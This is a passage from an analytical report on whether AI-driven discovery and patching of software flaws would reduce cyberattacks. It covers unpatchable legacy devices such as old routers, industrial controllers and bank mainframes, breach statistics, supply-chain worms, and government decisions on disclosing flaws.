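This is close to a worst case because it assumes that attackers exploit every patch on the first day, and so far they have exploited only a few. VulnCheck counted 45 percent more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, much as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, about the usual rate.

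But those figures end just as disclosures of serious flaws were rising. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws published in June alone by the large software makers and projects it tracks. VulnCheck itself warns that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a CVE is published, so the effect of these disclosures may not be visible yet. At $2,000 each, exploits are also cheap enough to remove one of the main reasons attackers ignored most patches.

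Mass patching therefore probably does raise the risk for a few months on machines that update slowly, though by less than the table implies. The danger passes quickly for browsers and other software that updates within days, but it persists on devices that never receive the fix. Leaving the flaws alone isn't safe either, because rediscovery has become more common. Companies can shorten the dangerous period by letting more software update itself and by combining many fixes into one tested update. Rewriting the riskiest components in memory-safe languages would reduce the number of urgent patches.

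## How much legacy and embedded code cannot be fixed?

A router whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates keeps its flaws until somebody throws it away. Some hospital equipment, factory controllers and bank programs also stay unpatched for years. In most of these cases a competent engineer could write the fix, but getting it onto the machine is hard.

### What blocks the fix

Engineers normally fix a program by changing its source code and recompiling it. If the source code is lost, they have only the machine instructions to work with. In 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Equation Editor, an old Office component from another company. Outside researchers compared the versions before and after the fix and found nearly every instruction in its old place. A compiler would have moved many of them, so somebody had almost certainly edited the compiled program by hand. Two months later, after people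 had found more flaws in the component, Microsoft removed it.

More often, the source code exists but the manufacturer no longer maintains it. TechRadar's *This critical severity flaw in D-Link DSL gateway devices* reports that attackers have been exploiting several old D-Link routers since at least November 2025. A stranger can put a command into one of the network settings, and the router runs it. D-Link had ended support for these models years earlier, and security researchers advise owners to replace them.

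A company can reverse a decision to end support. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows XP in 2014, but it released a free XP patch within a day when the WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017. It already had the patch because it was still writing them for customers who paid for extended support. Regular support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025, and businesses can pay for up to three more years of updates.

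Some devices install only software that carries their manufacturer's digital signature. *Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) gives Amazon's Echo and Apple's HomePod as examples. The signature check stops attackers from installing their own software, but it also prevents anyone but the manufacturer from repairing the device, even after the manufacturer has lost interest in it.

Fixing medical devices can also involve a regulator. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers. Patients had to visit a clinic to receive it, and the update carried a very small risk of making the pacemaker malfunction. The agency says that manufacturers usually don't need its approval for changes that only improve security, so people often blame it too much for unpatched devices. Manufacturers still have to test that a patch doesn't affect treatment,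 and a hospital that patches a scanner without the manufacturer's agreement may lose its support contract.

Other machines, such as those in a water plant, can't easily stop and may run for months between planned shutdowns. Some industrial flaws also need more than a quick restart to fix. In 2021 Rockwell Automation acknowledged that attackers could obtain a secret key that its Logix controllers use to recognise the engineers' software. Rockwell said a patch couldn't solve this and told customers to protect the network around the controllers instead.

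Banks keep accounts and process payments on large computers called mainframes, whose programs are hard to fix and risky to replace. IBM still maintains the machines, but the programs belong to the banks. Many are decades old, and the people who understood them have retired. In 2018 the British bank TSB tried to move its customers from an old system to a new one over a weekend. The failure locked as many as 1.9 million customers out of their accounts and cost the bank about £330 million.

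### Nobody knows how many there are

There is no reliable worldwide total for legacy and embedded code that cannot be fixed. Even one organisation's devices are hard to list. In December 2023 the White House budget office told US agencies to list their networked devices by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, reviewed 22 agencies two years after that deadline. Fifteen had made a list, 11 were keeping theirs up to date, and 10 had recorded everything required, such as each device's software version, but only seven had done all three.

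The agencies have some good reasons for not having complete lists of their devices. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the housing department installed a new tracking system and discovered more than 160 devices that the old one had missed. NASA officials said tools that find devices by sending them queries can disrupt sensitive equipment. Even a complete list may not show which devices are vulnerable. According to TechRadar, D-Link has said that model numbers don't reliably show which of its routers have the flaw, so someone has to inspect the firmware, the software built into the device.

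The available figures cover parts of the problem:

- *Homes.* Jänich and colleagues cite a scan of 16 million home networks in which 40 percent of households had at least one vulnerable device. The data came from users of the antivirus company Avast and are now about seven years old. Some of the devices merely had weak passwords.
- *Factories.* Claroty, which sells monitoring for industrial and medical equipment, reported in 2025 that 12 percent of nearly a million industrial devices had a flaw that attackers were known to have used.
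- *Hospitals.* Claroty also looked at 351 healthcare organisations and found at least one medical device with such a flaw in almost all of them. That sounds alarming but says little about the share of devices, because a hospital may have thousands.
- *Ordinary business computers.* The closest figure is Qualys's 9 percent of known-exploited flaws with no sign of a fix. Qualys sells vulnerability scanning.

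These companies count their own customers' machines, and customers who pay for monitoring may maintain their equipment better than average. Some known flaws can also be fixed, and some of the industrial devices Claroty counted probably have a patch that can be installed at the next shutdown. As a rough guess, around a tenth of the equipment on organisations' networks has a serious flaw that stays open for a long time, and the share that nobody could fix at any price is much smaller.

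The amount of code that cannot be fixed will stay high because machines outlast the support for their software. Microsoft has usually supported a version of Windows for about ten years, while factories often keep a controller for twenty. A machine installed with a five-year-old version of Windows and used for twenty years would run for fifteen of them without regular support.

### What an old router gives an attacker

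Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers who work for the Chinese state, ran a network of hijacked routers and similar equipment between October 2022 and January 2024, according to MITRE's *KV Botnet Activity*. Most of the devices were no longer supported. The hackers used them to hide their connections to energy and telecoms companies, among others, and to organisations on the US island of Guam.

A power company in Texas may get suspicious if it sees someone in China signing in at night. So a hacker there first connects to a small firm's router in Houston, and from there to the power company, which sees an ordinary American address. The router's owner notices nothing, because the internet connection still works.

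The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* reports that Volt Typhoon used only hundreds of routers in the United States, nearly all of them Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received patches. FBI director Christopher Wray said the hackers were preparing to harm American civilians in a future conflict.

In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the malicious software from these routers remotely and blocked them from contacting the hackers. The operation didn't remove the flaws. When an owner restarts a router, the blocking ends and the hackers can infect it again. The U.S. Department of Justice therefore urged owners to replace their old routers.

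A patient state needs only a few hundred routers as relays, so even a very successful hardening program could leave it enough. Suppose a country has 100 million home and small-office routers, and a program makes 99.9 percent of them safe. The other 100,000 would still be more than a hundred times as many as Volt Typhoon used. Hardening can still make relays scarcer, and it may make a botnet of millions impossible.

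Other attackers want the same devices. *Russian hackers keep finding their way into critical networks through neglected routers* (Vargas, 2026) describes a July warning from agencies in several countries that Russian state-backed hackers were getting into critical infrastructure through neglected routers. According to BGR's *The FBI Warns Americans To Replace These Wi-Fi Routers*, the FBI has named 12 old models, mostly from Linksys, that attackers collect into botnets. Some of these attackers sell access to the routers to people who want to hide where their traffic comes from. Akamai's *CVE-2025-29635* reports that in March 2026 attackers began adding a D-Link router to the Mirai botnet, six months after D-Link had retired the model.

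An unsupported device on a company's own network is more dangerous, because attackers can enter the network through it. Edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and the gateways that let staff work from home, sit between an organisation's network and the internet. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), which the US agency CISA wrote with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that state hackers break into old edge devices and go on to reach modern, fully patched systems behind them.

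Suppose a large organisation has 200 such devices, and each has a 1 percent chance of being unsupported and open to attack. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. If each device's chance were 0.1 percent, the figure would be 18 percent. In reality, neglected devices cluster in badly run organisations, so the risk is lower than this in well-run organisations and higher in the others.

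Attacks on old industrial devices can also cause physical damage. GAO describes a cyberattack on Poland's energy sector that damaged remote units, corrupted firmware and disrupted the link between facilities and the companies that distribute power. In July 2026 attackers changed the passwords on controllers at American water systems, so staff had to run equipment by hand and some residents had to boil their water.

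Such devices don't offer much computing power. Five hundred home routers with 256 megabytes of memory each would have 128 gigabytes in total, roughly as much as one AI chip in a data centre. They would also have to exchange data over slow home connections, which makes them useless for running a large AI model. Old office computers and servers are more powerful, but few contain AI chips.

### Ordering people to replace them

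In February 2026 CISA ordered US civilian agencies to get rid of unsupported edge devices. According to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*, the deadlines run from the day of the order:

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Install any supported update, unless it would disrupt an essential function |
| May 2026 | Report devices that appear on CISA's list of unsupported models |
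| February 2027 | Remove the listed devices whose support has ended |
| August 2027 | Remove all other unsupported edge devices |
| February 2028 | Have a process that finds and removes devices before their support ends |

This is the right remedy for routers and firewalls. Replacing a device removes every flaw in the old one, including undiscovered ones, and brings several more years of patches. But the order exempts operational technology, meaning equipment that controls physical processes, such as the controllers in a power or water plant. It also doesn't apply to the military, private companies or homes.

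The agencies have to pay for the replacements themselves. The government is running a sprint to see how quickly they can deal with unsupported devices using existing resources, according to ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026). The reliance on existing resources suggests that no new money is coming.

Enforcement is weak as well. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that the order is legally binding but that CISA doesn't fine agencies that ignore it. In September, the inspector general of CISA's parent department concluded that CISA has no legal power to enforce its orders. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* (2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the June 2025 deadline for adopting the safeguards required by an earlier order on cloud security. Some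 agencies will probably still have unsupported firewalls in 2028.

For everybody else, replacing old equipment is optional. The owner of a hijacked router rarely suffers when a spy routes traffic through it, so has little reason to spend $100 on a new one. A government could pay instead. A million routers at that price would cost $100 million, plus installation. The Institute for Progress wants to spend the same $100 million on rewriting open-source code in Rust. Replacing a factory's controllers is far more expensive, because engineers have to stop production and retest the whole line.

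### Making manufacturers responsible

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to stop manufacturers from abandoning new products. Most of its rules apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that manufacturers will have to deal with flaws for at least five years after selling a product, or for its expected lifetime if that is shorter. They must also consider how long people will really use the product, so the maker of an industrial controller should offer more than five years.

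According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), part of the law is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

The law does much less for equipment that people already own. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) notes that products on the market before December 2027 are generally exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. The exception is the duty to report, which covers products of any age and continues after support ends, though manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws. If a manufacturer learns that attackers have exploited its ten-year-old router, it must tell the authorities but doesn't have to fix the router.

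Even a warning within a day could help internet providers block an attack or tell customers to unplug a device. The law also doesn't cover medical devices, which have their own EU rules, and Jänich and colleagues point out that buyers often get the cheapest gadgets directly from foreign sellers, bypassing existing safety standards. The law should still make a big difference to ordinary routers during the 2030s. Manufacturers will have to pay for the extra years of support, and will presumably pass some of the cost on to buyers.

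### Putting a safe machine in front of an unsafe one

If engineers can't fix a machine's flaws, they can keep attackers away from it by putting it on a separate network and sending all its traffic through a gateway. The gateway might let a hospital scanner send images to one particular server and block everything else. An attacker on the internet then can't reach the scanner to exploit its flaws.

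Isolating a device behind a gateway works against unknown flaws and even stolen passwords. The July attacks on water systems were possible because the controllers were accessible from the internet. A patch would not necessarily have stopped someone from changing a password, but a gateway that blocked unauthorized connections would have. DARPA's helicopter test suggests that strong separation can hold even against professional attackers.

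But the gateway itself becomes a target, because state hackers look for edge devices such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. CISA's *ED 25-03* told agencies to check their Cisco firewalls for signs of a break-in because hackers were exploiting flaws in them, including one that let an attacker run code remotely. Agencies also had to disconnect models that were no longer supported. A badly maintained gateway protects an old machine from casual attackers, but a skilled attacker can use it to reach everything behind it. A small gateway with a verified core would be much better, and one product could protect thousands of different old machines.

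Separation takes a lot of work too. Someone has to find out which machines need to communicate, and a mistake can stop a production line. Technicians who used to repair equipment from home need another way to reach it. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports on the government's wider effort to stop trusting devices just because they are inside the network. In November auditors found that only five of 22 agencies had fully followed the planning guidance the audit covered. A CISA official blamed old technology, tight budgets and staff shortages, and gave the Federal Aviation Administration's systems as an example. He also said that agencies could do a lot with tools they already own.

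#### Filtering out known attacks

A gateway can also inspect the traffic it lets through. If an old machine runs the picture program, the gateway could open each incoming file, read the stated caption length and reject the file if the length is over 100. This is often called virtual patching. It costs little once the gateway is installed, and an engineer can undo it in a minute if it blocks something useful.

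A filter can still miss attacks if it matches a published example too closely. Akamai recorded attacks on D-Link's retired router that differed from the example researchers had published. The requests left out several of the usual headers and any proof that the sender had logged in, but the router still ran the commands. A filter that checked every request to the vulnerable settings page for commands would have caught these attacks.

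Filters can't read encrypted traffic unless the gateway has the keys, and they don't stop unknown attacks. They are most useful while a company waits for a shutdown or a replacement. AI could write better filters quickly, because writing one is similar to writing a patch and doesn't require access to the old machine.

### Patching without the manufacturer

The most interesting technical approach is to repair the compiled program. A decompiler can turn machine instructions back into something like C. An engineer could then add a missing length check, compile the result and put it back.

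In practice this usually fails. Suppose the picture program keeps each picture's width, height and caption in one record. The decompiler may show them as three unrelated variables, and the compiler may then store them in a different order. The rest of the program still uses the old order, so it reads the width as the caption.

Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, built a system that avoids this by copying the original program's memory layout. It recompiles only the functions that need changing and leaves everything else where it was. They tried it on 14 real flaws in two sets of widely used command-line tools and fixed 13.

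They also asked 18 people to patch three of those flaws, with and without the system, in at most half an hour each. With the system, the participants succeeded in all 54 attempts and took about seven minutes on average. Without it, they succeeded twice. Three AI models from 2025, including GPT-5, succeeded in all 27 attempts with the system, taking 12 to 40 seconds each, and failed in all 27 without it. In those failed attempts, the models had usually written the right fix at first, then abandoned it when the program crashed for reasons they couldn't identify.

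Results would be worse on most abandoned software. The people and the models had the official source-code fix and only had to translate it. Dai and colleagues also chose flaws with clear fixes and a published way to trigger a crash. In a broader test of thousands of functions, their system produced working versions of about 81 percent with a commercial decompiler and 46 percent with a free one. Their tests may also have missed subtle changes in behavior.

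Many cheap devices run firmware containing old copies of open-source components that the original project has long since fixed. Match & Mend, a system by Jänich and colleagues, compiles the fixed version and compares it with the copy in the device. It then transplants only the blocks of instructions that differ and corrects the memory addresses inside them. In 30 firmware images for routers and similar devices, it patched 126 of 131 vulnerable copies.

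In that test they confirmed that the patched components still worked, but not that attacks would now fail. A second, more informative test used components they had compiled themselves and inputs that triggered the flaws. The system fixed the flaw without breaking anything in 32 of 42 cases (76 percent). They didn't install any of the patched firmware on a real device.

Installing the patches is probably the bigger obstacle. Jänich and colleagues argue that the careless security that leaves cheap devices in need of these patches also makes the patches possible to install, since many of the devices don't check signatures. That is true for an expert with physical access to the device. Most owners of an old router don't know it has a flaw, and a failed firmware update can leave the router unable to start. A company with 5,000 identical cameras might find the work worthwhile, but a household is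 better off buying a new router.

The method also depends on someone having already fixed the flaw. The command flaws in D-Link's routers seem to be in the company's own settings pages, so no open-source project has a fix to transplant. An AI system would have to work out the fix from the machine instructions alone. Models can read such code, as Claude showed when it built Windows exploits from compiled patches. But AI-written patches are often wrong even when the model has the source code, so people would need to test these carefully.

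### Who could remove the obstacles

The main obstacles to securing home and small-office routers are money and the lack of anyone responsible for fixing them. The flaws are familiar, replacements are cheap, and the FBI has shown that a government can reach hijacked routers remotely with a court's permission. But the manufacturer has already sold the device, the owner isn't the victim, and the victim doesn't know which router the attack came through. Internet providers may be in the best position to act, because they can see which old models are on their networks and already supply many of the routers.

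Keeping old Windows machines patched is also mostly a matter of money. Microsoft can write patches for a retired version for as long as it chooses, and customers who pay get them. Computers inside scanners and machine tools are more expensive to patch because the equipment's manufacturer has to test each update. The manufacturer may also prefer to sell a new model. Regulators could require manufacturers to say at the time of sale how long they will provide patches, and hospitals could refuse to buy equipment that will be patched for only a short time.

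When a device accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, outsiders without the signing key may be unable to install even a perfect patch. The manufacturer could remove this technical barrier with little effort by letting owners turn off the signature check, in person, once support ends. This would also help an attacker who has the device in hand, but few people who attack home routers have physical access to them.

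Industrial controllers and bank mainframes are technically harder to fix. Their owners can buy replacements, but they can't switch a working plant or a bank's accounts over quickly or safely. AI may eventually help most here, by explaining old programs and testing their replacements before anyone turns off the originals. Until then, isolation is the best protection for most of these machines, and some will need it for a long time. A controller sold in Europe in November 2027 won't be covered by the new support rules and could still be running in 2047.

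## Would hardened software stop criminals and hostile states?

Finding and fixing flaws, rewriting old code and proving new code correct all make software harder to exploit, but they don't stop an attacker who signs in with an employee's password. The effect of hardening on crime and espionage therefore depends on how often intruders need a software flaw and what they would do without one.

### How intruders get in

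Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate break-ins. Mandiant's figures, which Kutscher presents, cover only the company's own investigations in 2025. The table shows the main ways in:

| How the intruder first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31% | 32% |
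| Phishing (Mandiant: email only) | 16% | 6% |
| Live deception (Mandiant: phone calls only) | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen password or other credential | 13% | 9% |
| Access that another intruder already had | Not listed | 10% |
| Hijacked or malicious website | Not listed | 8% |
| Insider | Left out | 6% |
| Compromised supplier | Counted separately | 5% |

The two reports give similar figures for flaws, although they count different things. Verizon counts only cases in which data reached someone who shouldn't have it, while Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40 percent of its investigations. Mandiant also treats access taken over from another intruder as a separate route, even though the first intruder must also have got in by some route.

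The largest apparent disagreement is about suppliers. Verizon says 48 percent of breaches involved another company, while Mandiant's figure is 5 percent. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* explains that Verizon counts flaws in a supplier's product, thefts of data a supplier was storing, and attacks through a supplier's connection to its customer. A single break-in can therefore be part of both the 31 percent and the 48 percent. Mandiant counts only attackers who came in through another organisation's accounts or systems.

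Some groups of victims report far fewer exploited flaws. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, and only 18 percent blamed a flaw, down 14 percentage points in a year. Half blamed malicious email or phishing. Mandiant's figure for flaws is higher, at 27 percent of its ransomware cases, perhaps because its investigators see different victims or trace the attack further back. Mandiant also found that only 6 percent of break-ins to cloud services began with a flaw, while 23 percent began with a phone call.

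All of these break-ins happened before or soon after AI became very good at finding software flaws. The share of break-ins that Verizon attributes to flaws had already risen from 20 to 31 percent in a year, so it may be higher by now.

### How much would break-ins fall?

Suppose a share v of break-ins begins with a software flaw, hardening blocks a share r of those, and a share s of the blocked attackers get in some other way. Break-ins then fall by v × r × (1 − s).

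Take 1,000 break-ins, of which 300 begin with a flaw. If hardening blocks 90 percent of those, it stops 270 attackers. If half of them then succeed with a phone call or a stolen password, hardening has prevented 135 break-ins, or 13.5 percent. The next table repeats this with the reported values of v, keeping r at 90 percent:

| Source of v | v | Fall if nobody switches | Fall if half switch | Fall if 90% switch |
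|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 31% | 27.9% | 14.0% | 2.8% |
| Mandiant, all cases | 32% | 28.8% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Mandiant, ransomware | 27% | 24.3% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| Sophos, ransomware | 18% | 16.2% | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| Mandiant, cloud | 6% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

Except for cloud services, the choice of source matters much less than the guess about switching. An r of 90 percent is also generous, because many flaws in open-source projects have no fix and companies take a long time to install the fixes that exist. If hardening blocked only half of the attacks that use flaws, and half of the attackers switched, Verizon's figure would give a fall of about 8 percent.

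The formula counts all break-ins equally, so it probably underestimates how much hardening would help. In 2025 criminals used one flaw in Oracle's business software to steal documents from many companies, and sent extortion emails weeks later. Mandiant saw the malicious program from that campaign more often than any other that year. By contrast, someone who tricks an employee over the phone usually gets into one company at a time.

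### What attackers did when a route closed

Nobody has measured how many attackers would switch to other methods if software flaws became scarce, but figures exist for other cases in which defenders closed one route of attack.

American shops began accepting chip cards widely around 2015. Criminals could easily copy the older magnetic stripes, but chips are very hard to copy. The Federal Reserve (2018) found that fraud with cards used in person fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016. Remote fraud, such as online purchases with stolen card numbers, rose by more, from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Cordray (2016), in *Why US Card Fraud Is Now Present and Accounted For*, noted that fraud had already shifted the same way in other developed countries.

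Some of the remote fraud would have happened anyway, because people were shopping online more. But if s were only 50 percent, switching would account for just $0.4 billion of the $1.2 billion increase. Remote fraud would then have grown by the other $0.8 billion, or 24 percent in one year, even without chips. That is possible, but the total fraud rate hardly changed, falling from $13.55 to $13.45 per $10,000 of payments.

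Microsoft closed a different route when it began blocking macros, small programs inside Office documents that attackers used to infect computers by email. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly puts the counts at just under 70 email campaigns in the first month and just over 21 in the last. Over the same period, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*, campaigns using compressed files and Windows shortcuts rose by 175 percent. If there were about 28 of these campaigns at the start, that rise would have replaced all of the lost macro campaigns.

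Attackers kept changing methods after that. IBM saw large campaigns using infected OneNote files in early 2023, but very few after March, probably because Microsoft had started blocking dangerous files embedded in OneNote documents. These counts cover attempts, so they don't show how many of the new methods worked.

Attackers may find software flaws harder to replace than macros. Sending a different kind of attachment takes much the same skills, while a group that scans the internet for vulnerable servers would have to learn to deceive people or buy access from someone else. Still, both cases suggest that many attackers switch when another route is easy. If 50 to 80 percent of criminals switched, Verizon's figure would imply 6 to 14 percent fewer break-ins.

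### What would criminals do instead?

Many criminals already buy access to the systems they attack. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* gives typical prices of about $700 for access to an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. The median ransom paid in Verizon's data was $139,875, so even an administrator's account costs less than 1 percent of that.

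Bought access is also cheaper than a new exploit for an attacker with only one victim in mind. Turning a Windows patch into an exploit with Claude Mythos Preview cost about $2,000, more than a criminal would pay for an administrator's account. But the same exploit costs only $20 per victim if it works against 100 companies. Hardening would remove this cheap way to attack many victims at once. It would probably also make bought access more expensive, since more criminals would want it and sellers would have fewer flaws to exploit.

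Criminals often don't need a new flaw. One group that uses Akira, one of the most common kinds of ransomware in 2025, gets in through known flaws in firewalls and similar devices. Getting companies to install existing patches or replace old devices could stop this group, but finding more flaws won't.

AI also helps criminals with attacks that don't depend on software flaws. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 attackers whom Anthropic had caught misusing its models. According to SpyCloud, 44 percent of the AI-assisted methods of breaking in involved phishing and 32 percent involved exploiting flaws. AI can write a convincing message in any language and adapt it to one person's job, which used to take a skilled fraudster some time.

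Criminals can get past software that has no flaws by making a phone call. One group calls a company's help desk, pretends to be an employee who has lost access, and asks for a new password and a change to the second login check. If the help desk agrees, the caller can log in even though the software is working as designed. Companies can make this harder by calling employees back on a known number and giving them physical security keys, which don't work on fake login pages. These measures are cheap compared with rewriting software, but they aren't part of the hardening program.

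### Once the intruder is inside

An intruder who has tricked an office worker starts with only that worker's permissions. To lock up a whole company's files, the intruder usually has to become an administrator and reach other machines. Software flaws can help. For example, the Windows exploits that Mythos Preview built let someone who can run a program on a machine take full control of it.

Hardening therefore also hinders some attackers who got in without using a flaw. Suppose a fifth of the other 69 percent of break-ins in Verizon's data need a flaw at a later stage. If r is 90 percent and half of the blocked attackers find another way, hardening would stop 6 percent of all break-ins from spreading, on top of the 14 percent it prevents at the start. The intruder could still read whatever the office worker could read.

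The true share is unknown, but once attackers are inside, passwords matter at least as much as software flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers misused passwords or other credentials at some stage in 39 percent of breaches, three times as often as they used them to get in.

Ransomware gangs also rely on ordinary tools. Mandiant found that they use legitimate programs much more often than malicious ones. For example, they compress stolen data with RAR and run commands on other machines with Microsoft's PsExec. Some gangs exploit a company's badly configured certificate system to create their own administrator accounts. Rewriting software in a memory-safe language won't fix a bad setting, but a search like the one Anthropic ran on open-source settings might find it.

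### Spies who can wait

States have the same options as criminals and more time. Mandiant's espionage cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all break-ins. An intelligence service may also want access to one particular ministry, while a criminal can move on to an easier victim.

If a state has four independent ways into a government ministry, each with a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 94 percent. If hardening removes one of the four completely, the chance is still about 88 percent.

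States can also keep zero-days in reserve. RAND estimated in 2017 that other people discover about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile each year, so half would remain undiscovered after about 12 years. If AI raised that rate to 50 percent, half would be gone in a year, and the state would have to keep finding or buying replacements. But a state with 20 zero-days would still have an 88 percent chance of keeping at least one even if defenders had a 90 percent chance of finding each one. It could use a surviving zero-day only against targets running the affected software.

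Attackers can do a lot with a few zero-days. Google counted 90 that attackers used in 2025, according to a SecurityWeek headline. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before the patch came out in April 2025, and Mandiant tracked six more afterwards, including several suspected Chinese espionage groups.

Attackers also have ways in that don't require a software flaw. North Korea gets its citizens hired as remote IT workers under false or stolen identities, and their employers give them accounts. These workers made up most of Mandiant's insider cases, and several stayed for more than a year. They mainly earn money for the regime, but a spy could use the same method. Criminals have also bribed employees and contractors for their passwords, and a state could afford to do the same.

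A state can also go through a supplier. Mandiant describes a Chinese-linked group that broke into an online software provider and used the provider's access to enter the systems of two customers, one of them a US government body. The group attacked the provider with SQL injection, in which an outsider slips commands to a database through a badly written program. Once inside the customers' systems, it looked for files on national security and trade. Hardening the provider's software might have protected both customers, so hardening may stop some supplier attacks too.

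Hardening should matter more when a state wants access to thousands of networks, or to large numbers of routers like those Volt Typhoon hijacked. Planting an employee in each organisation would be slow and risky, while one flaw in a widely used product can give the state access to many of them in a week. So hardened software is unlikely to keep a determined state out of a particular ministry, but it could make mass espionage and preparations for sabotage much more expensive.

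### Malicious updates that spread themselves

The Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025 spread through npm, a public collection of components that JavaScript programmers download. When a programmer installed an infected component, a hidden script searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the programmer's own components and released them as new versions. Anyone who installed those versions could pass the infection on in the same way.

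Miasma followed in June 2026. The Atlantic Council cites an estimate that recent attacks of this kind affected tens of thousands of open-source projects. States also use the method. An attack linked to North Korea targeted Axios, a component that many JavaScript programs use to exchange data with websites. In April 2026, the attack affected a developer tool at OpenAI and could have let the attackers misuse the certificate that Mac computers use to verify that a program comes from OpenAI.

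An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version of a component even if the component is memory-safe and every earlier version was free of flaws. The programmer's computer accepts the new version because it comes from the usual account. Maintainers can protect themselves with physical security keys and publishing keys that expire within minutes. Users can put off routine updates for a few days, but delaying a security patch leaves them exposed to a known flaw.

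A patient attacker can even become a maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping with xz, a compression component in many versions of Linux, and gradually took over much of the work from the tired volunteer who maintained it. In early 2024 this person added a hidden way into machines that used xz. A Microsoft engineer discovered it by chance because his logins had become about half a second slower. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, but many people suspect a state because the attack took so much patience.

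AI could help by reading every new version of a component for suspicious changes. This differs from looking for mistakes, because someone who adds malicious code tries to hide what it does.

### Are these the flaws attackers would have used?

Attackers had exploited only two of Anthropic's 442 CVEs, so VulnCheck concludes that the danger of these flaws "isn't adding up". A more charitable explanation is that the fixes arrived before attackers could exploit the flaws.

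VulnCheck's count of two exploited flaws out of 442 doesn't show whether fixing the rest prevented any attacks. Attackers might have found and used 20 of the other 440 if Anthropic had never looked. In that case, fixing those 20 in time would be a considerable success, but VulnCheck would still count only two exploited flaws. It would count the same two if attackers would never have used any of the other 440.

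Two exploited flaws is also a small number to draw conclusions from. If the 442 flaws were exploited at the 1.3 percent rate that VulnCheck found for AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026, the expected number would be about six, with about a 7 percent chance of two or fewer. Many of the 442 are only months old, so evidence of more attacks may still appear.

Some separate evidence suggests that AI has been searching in the wrong places. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were in commercial products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Anthropic's public findings are in open-source projects, and many are in components that an attacker can reach only through another program. A flaw in such a component may matter less than one in a company's firewall. Microsoft and other companies are scanning their own products, but outsiders can't see most of the results.

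A better test would compare programs over time. If AI is removing flaws that attackers would have used, new zero-day attacks should decline more in heavily scanned programs such as Firefox than in similar programs that have been scanned less. The test would need several years of data, because even popular programs have only a few known zero-day attacks a year.

### Do governments want everyone's software to be secure?

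Governments attack software as well as defend it, so hardening would hurt some of their agencies. Intelligence services use flaws to spy on other states, and police use them to read suspects' messages or identify people who hide online. In 2015 the FBI used a secret exploit against people who visited a child abuse site with Tor Browser, a version of Firefox that conceals its user's location. Prosecutors later dropped at least one case rather than reveal how the exploit worked.

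When a US agency finds a zero-day, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret. They are supposed to weigh how useful it is for spying or police work against the danger to everyone who uses the software. In its first public figures, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but didn't say how many it kept secret.

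The strongest argument for keeping flaws secret is that disclosing them helps rivals too. Chinese ministries and Iranian companies also use Linux and OpenSSL, so a fix to either protects them as much as it protects an American hospital. China doesn't give up the same advantage in return. Since 2021 it has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, which may give its spies an early look. After an Alibaba engineer reported the Log4Shell flaw to Apache, a Chinese ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it hadn't told the ministry promptly.

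The case for disclosing software flaws is that secrets leak and other people find the same flaws. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a Windows flaw for about five years before somebody stole the exploit. The WannaCry ransomware then used it to shut down computers around the world, including in British hospitals. AI further weakens the argument for secrecy because it makes a rival more likely to find the same flaw, which leaves companies in the agency's own country exposed.

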